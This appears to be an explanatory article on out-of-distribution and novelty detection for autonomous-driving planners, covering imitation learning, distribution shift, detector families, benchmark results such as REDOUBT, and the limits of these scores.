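# Novelty and out-of-distribution detection for autonomous driving: checking scenes and planned actions against human driving data

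## What a driving planner learns and what counts as unfamiliar

Novelty and out-of-distribution detection for autonomous driving checks, while a vehicle is driving, whether it is in a situation unlike those in its planner's training data. The planner is the part of a driving system that chooses the next movement of the ego vehicle (the vehicle that the system is driving). Many planners learn to make that choice from demonstrations, which are recordings of expert driving, usually by humans. The recordings cover some situations thousands of times and others hardly at all, and a planner is less reliable in the situations they rarely cover. Some checks score how unfamiliar the scene is, while others compare the planned movement with what human drivers do in such a scene. When a check raises an alarm, the vehicle replaces the plan with a fallback, such as slowing down or stopping.

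### Learning to drive from recordings

A planner takes a description of the scene and produces a plan (also called a trajectory), which is a sequence of future positions over the next few seconds. The description may consist of camera images and laser scans, or a ready-made list of lanes, vehicles and pedestrians. A controller turns the plan into steering and acceleration, but carries out only the beginning before the planner runs again on the new scene.

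Behavioural cloning, the simplest way to learn from demonstrations, works like fitting a curve. For every recorded moment, a training program compares the planner's output with what the driver did and adjusts the planner to reduce the difference. Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, writes the goal as finding the planner π that minimises the average of ℓ(π(o), a), where o is what the sensors recorded, a is what the expert did, and ℓ is a penalty for the gap between the two. The average covers only situations the expert encountered, so rare situations have little effect on it and those that never came up have none. According to *DriveMLP* (2026), imitation is still the dominant way to train planners because it scales well to large collections of human driving.

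Kieto's training set shows how lopsided such data can be. It holds about 3.3 hours of driving by the autopilot of CARLA, a driving simulator, in 448 recordings, most of them 30 seconds long. Kieto set quotas for left turns, right turns and driving straight on to balance the set, but a vehicle that turns at a junction spends most of its 30 seconds approaching and leaving it. As a result, 89% of the short windows used to train the planner show straight driving. Only 2% contain any braking. Throughout training, the planner's error on right turns stayed at about twice its error on straight stretches.

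Thin data matters more because mistakes compound, as each movement of the ego vehicle determines the next scene. A small steering error puts the vehicle slightly off the expert's line, where the demonstrations offer less guidance, and the next error is likely to be larger. Kieto cites the standard bound on this effect, which says that if a planner errs at a rate ε in the expert's situations, its extra penalty over T decisions can grow in proportion to T²ε. Roughly, there are T occasions for a first mistake, and each can spoil up to T later decisions. At 20 decisions a second, one minute of driving makes T equal to 1,200, so the worst case is on the order of a thousand times worse than if errors stayed isolated. The bound is only an upper limit, and Kieto reports that the finished planner drove for hours without a collision, though with no other traffic on the road.

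In *Shift & Drift*, Canevaro, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how planners perform outside their training data. They ran planners trained on nuPlan, a collection of driving in North America and Singapore, in simulation on 1,182 scenarios from four German cities and San Francisco. They scored the planners from 0 to 100 on a combination of safety, rule-keeping, progress and comfort. Diffusion Planner, an imitation-based planner, scored 89.87 on unseen nuPlan scenarios and 21.50 in Munich. In a separate test on the nuPlan scenarios, they added slowly varying errors to its steering and acceleration. Its score fell to 52.90 at the strongest setting, and in one run it drifted from the lane centre over several seconds and then crossed into oncoming traffic.

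Some of the drop must come from the new streets being harder, not just unfamiliar. They had far more pedestrians and cyclists. The score of PDM-Closed, a planner that follows hand-written rules and does not imitate human drivers, also fell, from 92.84 to 48.07 across the new cities, mostly because the planner made too little progress.

### Distribution, density and support

A distribution describes how often each kind of scene occurs in the driving from which the recordings were taken. The density at a scene is a model's estimate of how concentrated the training data are around it. The support is the set of scenes with density above zero or, in practice, above a negligible amount, since a fitted model seldom returns exactly zero. In a big city's driving, an ambulance going against the traffic has low density but is within the support, while a road sign from a country with entirely different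 signs may be outside it. Camera images are too large and varied for direct density estimates to work well, so many methods instead use the latent representation, which is the set of numbers a neural network uses internally to encode a scene. Both approaches produce a novelty score, a number meant to rise as an input becomes less like the training data.

Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, note that researchers have no generally agreed definition of out-of-distribution (OOD) data. In the plain sense, data are OOD if they come from a different distribution than the training data. Anomaly detection looks for points that differ markedly from the others, wherever they come from. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that such points may lie in low-density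 regions of the training distribution itself. The wrong-way ambulance is an anomaly of this kind. Data can also be OOD without being anomalous. Every frame from Munich is OOD for a planner trained on American data, yet many frames will show an ordinary street with parked cars, and a density model may well not flag them as unusual.

A single scene isn't enough to determine which source it came from. A detector on the road has to judge scenes as they arrive, and it usually computes a density, a distance or some measure of the model's uncertainty. Despite its name, an "OOD detector" therefore doesn't establish that a scene came from a different distribution. Terminology also varies between papers. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) uses "anomaly" for a sample from another distribution (a zebra among horses) and "outlier" for an improbable sample from the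 normal one, which is nearly the reverse of the usage above.

Rare inputs can harm a planner as much as a change in the source of its data. Sinha and colleagues observe that a model may predict badly on rare inputs even when training and deployment follow exactly the same distribution. Both cases involve epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and which more data would reduce. This differs from the uncertainty at a fork where half of all drivers go left and half go right, because more recordings would not change those odds.

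*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) adds another boundary, the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which the developers claim the system is safe. A detector built for European traffic signs may misread a Chinese sign, which is outside this domain. It may also misread European signs, which are inside the domain, either because they are rare and the training images contain too few examples or because of how the developers ran the training.

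Unfamiliar scenes also differ in what has changed. When snow covers a known road, the inputs look different, but most correct answers about them, such as which objects are cars, stay the same. Researchers call this covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while the distribution of correct answers given an input, p(y | x), does not. Snow is not a pure example for a planner, because it changes the correct speed even if it doesn't change the correct lane.

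When a police officer waves traffic through a red light, the light looks the same, but the response that the planner learned for it is now wrong. Hodge and colleagues use "concept shift" for a change in p(y | x), and "label shift" for cases that include the arrival of new classes of object. Both count as semantic shifts, not changes of appearance. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) report in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* that most OOD research aims to detect semantic shift, since a good model should handle changes of appearance by itself. By that reasoning, an alarm in snow is useful only if the planner drives badly in snow.

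The officer is probably also the harder case to detect. In *Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Bogdoll, Nitsche and Zöllner sort unusual driving situations into levels that are increasingly hard to detect: pixel, domain (which includes changes of weather), object, scene and scenario. An officer, a traffic light and a white line may each be familiar, with only their combination being new.

### Three questions about a scene and a plan

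Runtime checks involve three separate questions: whether the scene is unfamiliar, whether the plan is unlike what humans do in that scene, and whether the plan is dangerous. Discussions often conflate them, but four cases show why they need separate answers.

| Plan and scene | Is the scene unfamiliar? | Is the plan unlike what humans do in this scene? | Is the plan dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|
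| Driving on at a green light | No | No | No, provided that cross traffic stops |
| Stopping on an open motorway | No | Yes | Yes, because of the vehicles behind |
| Keeping lane into a coned-off lane | Yes, or at least rare | Yes, humans merge out of it | Yes |
| Crossing a solid line on an officer's signal | Yes | No, humans follow the officer | No, provided that the officer has cleared the way |

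A check on the scene alone would let the vehicle stop on the motorway, since nothing about the road is new. It would also raise an alarm about the officer even if the planner had found the right movement. Comparing the plan with human behaviour works better in both cases, but only if the check has data on how humans respond when an officer signals. Like the planner's training data, this data comes from demonstrations, and if they contain no officers, there is no basis for the comparison.

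The coned-off lane shows how a common movement can be wrong in an uncommon scene. Drivers keep their lane nearly all the time, so a check that scored movements without regard to the scene would rate keeping lane as the most normal movement, even with cones ahead. With data like Kieto's, where braking makes up 2% of the windows, the same check would treat braking as suspicious. The check needs to score how common a movement is given the scene, but there is little data for this scene. Xie, Rößle and colleagues (2026), in *WorkIng*, a set of recordings and simulations of motorway work zones, explain that such zones replace the standard traffic rules with local ones, and that they appear only incidentally in the general datasets from which planners usually learn.

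Waymo, which operates robotaxis in the United States, recalled nearly 4,000 of them in June 2026 after more than a dozen incidents in which vehicles entered closed construction zones (Miller, 2026, *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*). Some had driven past signs announcing that the ramp was closed (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). Waymo paused its freeway service and prepared a software update. The incidents show that vehicles in a professionally run fleet can repeatedly enter closed construction zones, but they are not evidence for or against any particular novelty detector.

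In the table, the answers about human behaviour and about danger agree, but they can differ. Many human drivers follow the car ahead too closely, which is dangerous, and few pass an empty playground at walking pace, which is harmless. Automatic measures of danger can also mark safe human driving as dangerous. When Canevaro and colleagues replayed the recorded human drivers in the new cities under nuPlan's default safety limits, the humans' score dropped from about 90 to 65, mainly because the limits marked safe manoeuvres in crowded streets as violations. The team loosened the limits before testing the planners. An unfamiliar scene also does not imply a bad plan. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026), scene novelty scores barely predicted one planner's failures.

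### Measuring detectors and planners

Tests of detectors often report AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If a detector has an AUROC of 0.8 for snow, it gives a random snowy scene a higher novelty score than a random familiar scene 80% of the time. AUROC is calculated without choosing a threshold, but a vehicle needs one to decide when to act on a score.

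FPR95 is the share of novel scenes that a detector accepts as familiar when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar scenes. If 30 out of 100 novel scenes pass as familiar at that threshold, FPR95 is 30%. The abbreviation stands for the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%. It misleads many readers because "positive" means familiar in the convention that Yang and colleagues describe, so a false positive is a missed novelty and lower values are better.

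The traditional measure for planners is average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between the planned positions and the human driver's recorded positions. A plan whose three points lie 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres from the recorded positions has an ADE of 1 metre. Final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last point, here 1.5 metres. Both measures compare the plan with what one driver did on one occasion, so a plan that passes a parked van a little wider than that driver did scores worse than one that matches the driver exactly, even if it is just as good.

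ADE is used in open-loop testing, which compares plans with a recording without carrying them out. In closed-loop testing, the plans steer the vehicle, usually in a simulator, so each error affects the situation the planner faces next. Suppose a planner steers the vehicle 20 centimetres too far left every second. An open-loop test puts the vehicle back on the recorded path before each new plan, so the measured error stays small. In a closed-loop test, the vehicle is a metre off the path after five seconds.

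The two kinds of test can give very different results. Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization*, ran a planner called VaVAM in closed loop and measured how far its plans lay from the human path. The median distance was 1.2 metres in episodes that ended in a collision and 2.0 metres in episodes that the planner completed, so by this measure the plans that preceded crashes were closer to human driving. They then smoothed the middle of each plan, which changed its average displacement error (ADE) by about 3 centimetres but raised the closed-loop score from 23.1 to 39.6. Part of the problem is that a planner can achieve a low displacement error without using much information about the road. *LaWanle* (2026) notes that on nuScenes, a widely used set of recordings, displacement metrics favour models that extrapolate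 the vehicle's current motion.

Newer open-loop scores, which simulate each plan briefly and grade it for collisions and progress, predict closed-loop performance better. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.90 between one such score and closed-loop performance across eight planners with results on both kinds of test, although some planners ranked differently on the two. Eight planners is a small sample, and *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) advises treating these scores as proxy evidence. The same caution applies to a runtime check tested only on recordings, because recordings leave out the situations that the planner's own errors would have led to.

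## How detectors score an unfamiliar scene

*Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) groups detectors by the source of a scene's novelty score: the network's final outputs, its latent representation, an attempt to reconstruct the input, or a generative model, such as one that estimates the density of the training data. These groups differ in what they require and in how much computation they add per scene.

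| Family | What the detector needs | Novelty score | Extra work for each scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | The network's final outputs | Low top probability, or high energy | Almost none |
| Distance | The latent representation, and statistics or stored examples from the training data | Distance to the training data | A matrix calculation, or a search through the stored examples |
| Reconstruction | The input, and a network that has learned to rebuild such inputs | Difference between the input and its reconstruction | At least one pass through a further network |
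| Density | The latent representation, and a fitted density model | Negative logarithm of the density | From one short formula to several passes through a network |

### Output confidence

A network that sorts inputs into K classes first computes a raw number for each class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits z₁ to z_K into probabilities:

p_c = exp(z_c) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

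The simplest detector takes the largest of these probabilities and treats a low value as a sign of novelty. This works if a network trained on cars and lorries spreads its probability more evenly when the image shows a camel. A planner that scores several candidate plans produces the same kind of output, with plans in place of classes. *From Pixel to Mask* (Zhao, Li and Guo, 2025) points out that such a detector needs neither the training data nor the network's parameters, which is useful when a carmaker buys its perception software from a supplier.

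The energy score uses the logits directly:

E = −T · log(exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(z_K/T))

T is a constant, often 1. Higher energy means a less familiar input. Suppose one scene produces the logits 8, 6 and 6, and another produces 2, 0 and 0. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the top probability is 79% in both cases. With T = 1, the energies are −8.2 and −2.2, so the second scene scores as less familiar.

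Both scores can miss unfamiliar scenes because networks often produce large logits for inputs unlike anything in their training data. Zhao and colleagues describe energy as reducing this overconfidence, not removing it. A familiar fork in the road can also produce a low top probability.

### Distance in latent space

Distance-based detectors look at the latent representation, before the network has boiled it down to a few outputs. The Mahalanobis distance summarises the training scenes by their mean μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how widely the features vary and how they vary together. For a new scene with latent vector f, the squared distance is:

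d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

The Mahalanobis distance measures distance in units of the usual spread. If one feature has a standard deviation of 2 and another, independent feature has one of 0.5, a shift of 2 counts as a distance of 1 along the first and 4 along the second. For a classifier, the detector keeps a mean for each class and uses the distance to the nearest one.

A nearest-neighbour detector avoids the assumption that the training scenes form one round cloud. It stores their latent vectors and measures the distance from the new scene to, for example, the tenth closest. The search takes longer as the stored set grows. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) includes a related pair of scores. One averages the similarity between the new image and every training image. The other compares the new image only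 with the average training image, so it needs the same amount of computation however large the training set is, but it loses information. If the training data form one cluster of city streets and another of motorways, their average may lie between the two, where there are no training scenes.

A detector of this kind usually examines one moment at a time. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the Mahalanobis distance does not respond to anomalies that leave the distribution of individual states unchanged. For example, a car on ice may have an ordinary speed and position at every instant, and the only anomaly is that braking does not slow it.

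### Reconstruction error

The use of reconstruction in self-driving vehicles dates from the early 1990s, when Pomerleau's *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation* described a small road-following network with a built-in measure of its reliability. The network took a 30-by-32-pixel camera image and produced a steering direction. Pomerleau added 960 outputs, one for each pixel, and trained the network to reproduce the image on them while it learned to steer. The training data were several hundred images recorded during about three minutes of human driving.

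The network had far fewer internal units than pixels, so it could not copy an arbitrary image. It could encode only features that were common in training, such as the position of the road edges. Pomerleau measured the match between the image I and its reconstruction R by their correlation:

ρ(I, R) = (mean of I·R − mean of I × mean of R) / (σ_I · σ_R)

Here I·R is the pixel-by-pixel product of the two images, and σ is the standard deviation of each image's pixels. Correlation is unaffected by overall brightness and contrast, which can differ between an image and its reconstruction even on a familiar road. The novelty score was 1 − ρ.

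This score and the network's steering error had a correlation of 0.92 on a quarter-mile stretch that began as a one-lane path and became a two-lane street. The system used the score to set its speed, driving faster when the reconstruction was good. It also ran several networks side by side, each trained for a different kind of road, and steered with whichever reconstructed the image best. With these networks, the test vehicle drove on one-, two- and four-lane roads at up to 30 miles per hour.

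The 0.92 comes from a single stretch of road, and Pomerleau attributes the method's success to the small number of internal units and the narrow range of training situations. Modern networks have more units and are trained on a wider range of situations. A modern autoencoder compresses the input x with an encoder f and rebuilds it with a decoder g. The usual score is the squared error ‖x − g(f(x))‖². *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of detectors for reinforcement learning, warns that a powerful autoencoder can sometimes rebuild unfamiliar inputs with low error too.

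### Density models

In this family, the novelty score is the negative logarithm of the density that a model estimates at the new scene's latent vector. A Gaussian mixture adds up K bell-shaped clusters:

p(f) = π₁ N(f | μ₁, Σ₁) + … + π_K N(f | μ_K, Σ_K)

Each cluster has its own centre and spread, and the weights π add up to 1. With one cluster, the negative log density equals half the squared Mahalanobis distance plus a constant, so the two scores rank scenes identically. Extra clusters let the model represent city streets and motorways separately.

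A normalising flow can represent more complicated shapes. It learns a reversible map g that turns the training data into a standard bell-shaped distribution, and computes the density as:

log p(f) = log N(g(f) | 0, I) + log |det J|

The matrix J describes how g stretches the space around f. In one dimension, if g doubles all distances, data points 1 unit apart land 2 units apart, so the density at the original point is twice the density at the point it maps to. In higher dimensions, the determinant of J provides this correction.

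Keser and colleagues fitted density models to the features of four vision foundation models, which are large networks pre-trained on broad collections of images. Their familiar data came from Cityscapes, a set of street images, and the unfamiliar data contained new objects, new conditions such as fog, or both. The density models identified unfamiliar images better than existing detectors did. When the team discarded the images with the highest novelty scores, a separate perception network made fewer errors on the rest. Such a detector can run alongside any planner because it does not need access to the planner's internals. However, its score is based on features that the planner does not use, so it may react to changes that do not affect the planner and miss some that do.

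In a 2026 comparison of nine detectors on simulated and real driving images, distance-based detectors performed best overall and most consistently, with density-based detectors close behind. Reconstruction-based detectors and those built on image-generating networks varied more across conditions. The unfamiliar images were all ordinary ones altered by three weather effects and four adversarial attacks (pixel changes chosen to mislead a network). The ranking therefore applies to changes in appearance and is little guide to how the detectors would handle unfamiliar situations, such as a police officer directing traffic in good weather.

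### REDOUBT: a density model for the planner's own representation

At the NeurIPS conference in 2025, Wang, Zhou and colleagues, in *REDOUBT*, presented a detector that estimates density in the planner's own latent representation. The planner's encoder combines the state of the ego vehicle, the other road users, static objects and the map into a latent vector. REDOUBT leaves the planner unchanged and learns how these vectors are distributed over the training scenes. (It also has a module that judges the plan.)

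It does so by flow matching. Picture a cloud of random points with a simple, known distribution, and a current that moves every point between time 0 and time 1 until the cloud has the same shape as the training data. A network learns the velocity u of this current at each place and time. For each training step, the program draws a random starting point z₀, the latent vector z₁ of a training scene, and a time t. It finds the point on the straight line between them:

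z_t = (1 − t) · z₀ + t · z₁

The velocity along this line is z₁ − z₀, and the program adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference ‖u(z_t, t) − (z₁ − z₀)‖². Many lines pass close to any point, so the network learns their average velocity there. Moving the points at these average velocities brings the cloud as a whole to the right shape.

To score a new scene, REDOUBT runs the current backwards, from the scene's latent vector z₁ to the point z₀ where it would have started. The log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the estimated density, is:

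log p₁(z₁) = log p₀(z₀) − ∫₀¹ ∇·u(z_t, t) dt

Here p₀ is the starting distribution, a mixture of equally weighted Gaussians with as many components as the planner has candidate plans. The integral corrects for how the flow u spreads points out or squeezes them together. The divergence, ∇·u, is the rate at which the flow pushes neighbouring points apart. If it were 0.5 along the whole path, a small region around the point would grow by a factor of about 1.65 and the density would fall by the same factor.

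Wang and colleagues compute the final score as a weighted average of the scene's log-likelihood and an energy-type measure of the planner's confidence in its candidate plans. In closed-loop tests where other road users react to the ego vehicle, adding the confidence measure raised the average AUROC only from 80.8% to 82.1%, so most of the detection performance came from the density model. AUROC rose more, from 78.5% to 83.0%, when they did not react. Scoring a scene took 3 to 11 milliseconds, depending on the planner, well within a 50-millisecond planning cycle.

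The experiments used scenes from nuPlan, which labels its recordings with 73 scenario types. The team ranked the types by frequency and treated the more common half, which makes up 95% of the data, as familiar and the rarer half as OOD. They trained four planners on familiar types only and tested the detectors on 19,685 scenarios, with at most 500 of each type. The table shows averages over the four planners, in percent.

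| Test | AUROC, best baseline | AUROC, REDOUBT | FPR95, best baseline | FPR95, REDOUBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop | 75.71 (nearest neighbours) | 85.16 | 73.53 (energy) | 55.08 |
| Closed-loop, others do not react | 75.53 (Gaussian mixture) | 83.00 | 73.50 (Mahalanobis) | 59.67 |
| Closed-loop, others react | 75.68 (Gaussian mixture) | 82.05 | 74.35 (nearest neighbours) | 61.48 |

REDOUBT clearly beats every baseline, but its FPR95 of 61% is poor for a safety check. With false alarms in 5 of every 100 familiar scenes, the detector misses about 61 of every 100 scenes of the rare types. The best baseline misses about 74. Among the baselines, distance and density again did better than output confidence. In the test with reactive traffic, the distance and density baselines had AUROCs between 73 and 76, while the four confidence scores ranged from 58 to 67.

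These results apply to new situations only to the extent that rare scenario types resemble them. The rare types are new in that the planners had no training examples with those labels. But the labels describe low-level driving attributes, and the recordings share their cities, sensors and map format with the training data. The held-out types include unprotected cross-turns and driving through a drop-off area without stopping. A planner trained on thousands of other turns has already trained on scenes quite similar to unprotected cross-turns, so it may have been correct to pass some of the 61 missed scenes.

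A truly new situation could be easier to detect because it differs more, or it could be impossible to detect because the planner's scene description leaves out what is new. For example, if the description has no entry for hand signals, no score computed from it can respond to one. It seems best to read the 61% as a miss rate only for uncommon manoeuvres in familiar cities, since the rate in work zones or on foreign roads could be higher or lower. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only on nuPlan, because they lacked a comparable planning dataset.

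### Gradients from "forecasting the past"

The Shifts dataset can be used to test detectors in new places and new weather, because its test recordings include two cities absent from the training set, Ann Arbor and Tel Aviv, as well as rain, sleet and snow. The dataset is for trajectory prediction, or forecasting where other road users will go, which many planners rely on. *Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) used it to test a detector outside the four families.

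Their starting point is that a prediction network shows its unfamiliarity with a scene in how strongly it would have to change to get the answer right. The right answer lies in the future, so they use a forecast that the detector can check at once. The method has four steps:

1. Split the last few seconds of a road user's recorded movement into an earlier and a later half.
2. Encode the earlier half with the prediction network's existing encoder, and let a small added decoder forecast the later half.
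3. Compute the loss L, which is large when the forecast gives low probability to what actually happened.
4. Compute the gradient of L with respect to h, the numbers entering the decoder's last layer, and take its length as the score: S = ‖∇_h L‖₂.

The gradient measures how much a small change in those internal numbers would change the loss. On Shifts, the score reached an AUROC of 71.0%, against 56.8% for the best earlier method, a Gaussian mixture on the latent representation. The loss itself was close to chance at 51.0%, as was the reconstruction error of an ordinary autoencoder at 50.0%. The same Gaussian mixture approach averaged about 76% on nuPlan's rare scenario types, so results from different benchmarks need to be compared with care. The networks also differ, but part of the gap may be because new weather changes a list of coordinates very little.

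It is less clear that the method will transfer. With the gradient taken at the latent representation instead of the last layer, the AUROC on Shifts dropped to about 60%, so a developer has to choose the right layer, which is hard without examples of the shift in question. In a second experiment, De Vita and colleagues removed left turns, right turns or fast driving from the training part of Argoverse, another prediction dataset, and treated the removed movements as unfamiliar. AUROCs were between 70% and 79%, higher than all baselines. However, the unfamiliar movements often had smaller gradients than the familiar ones, while the method relies on them having larger ones. On the road, nobody would know in advance whether a high or a low score meant that a movement was unfamiliar. The team attributes the reversal to unstable training after the removal of so much data.

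The detector also ran in a simple motorway and junction simulator, alongside a driving policy trained by reinforcement learning. One second before impact, the gradient score separated collisions at intersections from safe driving with an AUROC of 96.1%, compared with 64% to 68% for the baselines. The computation took 3 to 4 milliseconds. This test measbures detection of an imminent crash, which is valuable but easier to define than novelty. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 14 metres in one second.

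### Unknown objects on the road

A lost tyre may cover too few pixels to noticeably change the score of a whole scene, so obstacle detectors compute a novelty score for every pixel. Most build on semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns each pixel to a class such as road, car or person. Many apply the scores described above to each pixel.

*Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) compiles results from two benchmarks of real images with obstacles on the road. The obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan has 327 test images, some taken at night or in snow. LostAndFound-NoKnown has 1,043, with lighting, cameras and locations similar to those of Cityscapes, the dataset on which the segmentation networks usually train. The table below gives two measures in percent. Average precision summarises, over all thresholds, the share of flagged pixels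 that belong to obstacles. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal pixels that a detector flags when its threshold catches 95% of obstacle pixels. Papers in this field call this rate FPR95, a name used elsewhere for the same measure with the roles of familiar and novel reversed.

| Method | Training included sample outliers | SegmentMeIfYouCan: precision / false alarms | LostAndFound: precision / false alarms |
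|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | Yes | 95.1 / 0.08 | 79.3 / 22.6 |
| UEM | Yes | 94.4 / 0.10 | 81.0 / 1.5 |
| PixOOD | No | 88.9 / 0.3 | 85.1 / 4.5 |
| Maximum softmax | No | 15.7 / 16.6 | 30.1 / 33.2 |
| Normalising flow on latent features | No | 0.8 / 46.4 | 61.7 / 10.4 |

RbA flags pixels that fit none of the known classes. UEM compares how likely a pixel's features are under a model of outliers and under a model of normal data. PixOOD models the variation within each normal class. All three perform far better than maximum softmax, and the best false-alarm rates are very low. At a rate of 0.08%, a detector would wrongly flag 400 pixels in an image with 500,000 normal road pixels, equal in area to a patch of 20 by 20.

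The rankings differ between the two benchmarks, though. RbA's false-alarm rate rises from 0.08% to 22.6%. The normalising flow is mediocre on LostAndFound and fails completely on SegmentMeIfYouCan, perhaps because it assigns lower density to every pixel of a snowy or dark road, not just to the obstacle. Good pixel scores also don't guarantee good detection of whole objects. On a 0 to 100 measure that penalises both missed and invented objects, RbA scores 57 on SegmentMeIfYouCan, and the best method in the survey scores 78.

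The sample outliers in the table come from outlier exposure, in which developers paste objects from other image collections into street scenes and train the network to give them high novelty scores. In an experiment by Shoeb and colleagues, outlier exposure raised the average precision of a simple entropy score on SegmentMeIfYouCan from 42.7% to 81.5%, but made the network about 2 percentage points worse at segmenting ordinary objects. The researchers reasonably ask whether objects are still unknown once the network has trained on outliers, and whether it may overfit to the kinds it has seen.

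Two methods from 2026 avoid this by using large pre-trained models without further training. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026) draws an outline around the road in a segmentation network's output and treats any gaps inside it as possible obstacles. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, then compares each gap with descriptions of 19 known classes, and the method discards gaps that clearly match a known class, such as cars. The method had the highest average precision in the paper's comparison on another version of LostAndFound.

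*Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (Varghese, Hueger and Maag, 2026) uses SAM 2, a general segmentation model, to find the road, and gives high scores to pixels within the road area that SAM 2 does not confidently label as road. It then estimates depth from the same image and keeps only regions whose depth differs from that of the surrounding surface. This removes false alarms from manhole covers and lane markings, though it would presumably also remove a flat hazard such as an oil spill. The method guides SAM 2 with points marked low in the image, so an obstacle directly in front of the vehicle can cover one of these points and spoil the result.

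After detecting an unknown object, a car must still decide how to drive around it, and that depends on what the object might do: a deer, unlike a dropped crate, may run. Shoeb and colleagues found little research on how the output of obstacle detectors affects planning.

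## Why scene detectors confuse new with familiar

Even the best detector in the nuPlan tests missed most scenes of the rare types. Better training or a better density model might catch some of them, but other misses come from what the scores measure, so a better model would not prevent them.

Li and colleagues argue that most detectors measure the wrong thing, because a large distance or low confidence often accompanies novelty but can also occur when an input comes from the training distribution.

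### Features that the network never learned

Nothing in training makes a network learn a feature that does not help with its task, even if that feature is what makes a later input new. Li and colleagues trained a small image network to classify cats, trucks and airplanes with 95% accuracy, then tested it on dogs. Features that separate cats from vehicles, such as fur or legs, presumably fit dogs just as well. In the latent representation, the dogs overlapped almost entirely with the cats. Using the Mahalanobis distance to detect the dogs gave an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

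A planner's encoder could discard a police officer's hand signal in the same way, even if the camera image shows it. If the demonstrations contain no officers directing traffic, the position and speed of people at the roadside may be enough to reproduce what the human drivers did. The encoder could then give an officer nearly the same latent vector as a waiting pedestrian.

Li and colleagues tested how much this matters in larger networks, using four image classifiers trained on ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their unfamiliar images showed objects from outside those classes (ImageNet-OOD), textures, and plants and animals. For each pairing of classifier and unfamiliar set, they built an "oracle", a linear classifier trained on labelled features from both familiar and unfamiliar images, which a real detector never has. On the harder sets, even the oracle could not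 separate the two groups cleanly. The researchers treat its shortfall from a perfect AUROC as error that no detector using those features can remove. However, the test shows this only for linear separation, and a more flexible classifier might do somewhat better.

The oracle also did much better than the real detectors, which suggests a second problem. The Mahalanobis distance adds up deviations in every direction, and most directions are unrelated to the novelty. Suppose a network has 256 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1. The squared distance of a familiar input then averages about 256, with a standard deviation of about 23. If a new object shifts a single feature by 4, it adds about 16 to the squared distance, which is less than one standard deviation. With only 32 features, including the relevant one, the average is 32 and the standard deviation is 8, so the same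 shift adds about two standard deviations.

Li and colleagues measured this effect by reducing the features to between 32 and 256 combinations, which they chose using the unfamiliar images. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, the combinations that worked best for one set of unfamiliar images worsened detection of the other sets. A developer therefore cannot choose the combinations in advance without knowing what the next unfamiliar scene will contain.

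### Ambiguity about the answer

Confidence-based detectors have the same problem with missing features, because a network computes its outputs from its features. They also treat uncertainty about the label as evidence that the input came from outside the training distribution. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mug, so more than one label is correct. Networks were less certain about these photographs than about others in ImageNet, although both kinds come from the training distribution. When Li and colleagues used confidence scores to distinguish the multi-object photographs from ImageNet-OOD images, the AUROC was only about 0.6.

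Detectors also make the opposite error and treat unfamiliar images as familiar. A small network trained to separate cars from trucks classified dogs as trucks, as confidently as it did real trucks. Across 14 larger networks and the three sets of unfamiliar images, the top softmax probability had an average FPR95 of 66.5%. The largest network did better but still accepted 45% to 56% of unfamiliar images, depending on the set.

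On the road, a confidence-based detector could raise an alarm at a familiar fork and miss a coned-off lane that the planner is almost certain it should follow. Li and colleagues found that adding the confidence score to the Mahalanobis distance improved detection for only some combinations of network and images, because missing features affect both measures.

### Ensembles, outlier exposure and scale

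An ensemble consists of several networks trained from different starting points, and their disagreement is used to estimate epistemic uncertainty. Li and colleagues object that the networks disagree about which known answer is correct. With enough familiar training data, they would agree on almost every input, but an unfamiliar kind of object would be as new to them as before. The researchers tested a simplified substitute for an ensemble by estimating the uncertainty in the final layer of a network that classified airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added familiar training data, the uncertainty shrank and the network got worse at detecting new inputs. This decline may be slower in an ensemble of whole networks, because a single layer has few parameters for the data to determine, while whole networks can keep disagreeing on inputs far from their training data.

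Outlier exposure improved the obstacle detectors above. In Li and colleagues' test on small photographs, it also improved detection of most sets of unfamiliar images, but not of handwritten digits, which look very different from the sample outliers. However, it reduced the network's accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects whose appearance had changed, for example through noise or blur. This makes it poorly suited to vehicles, which have to recognise cars in snow.

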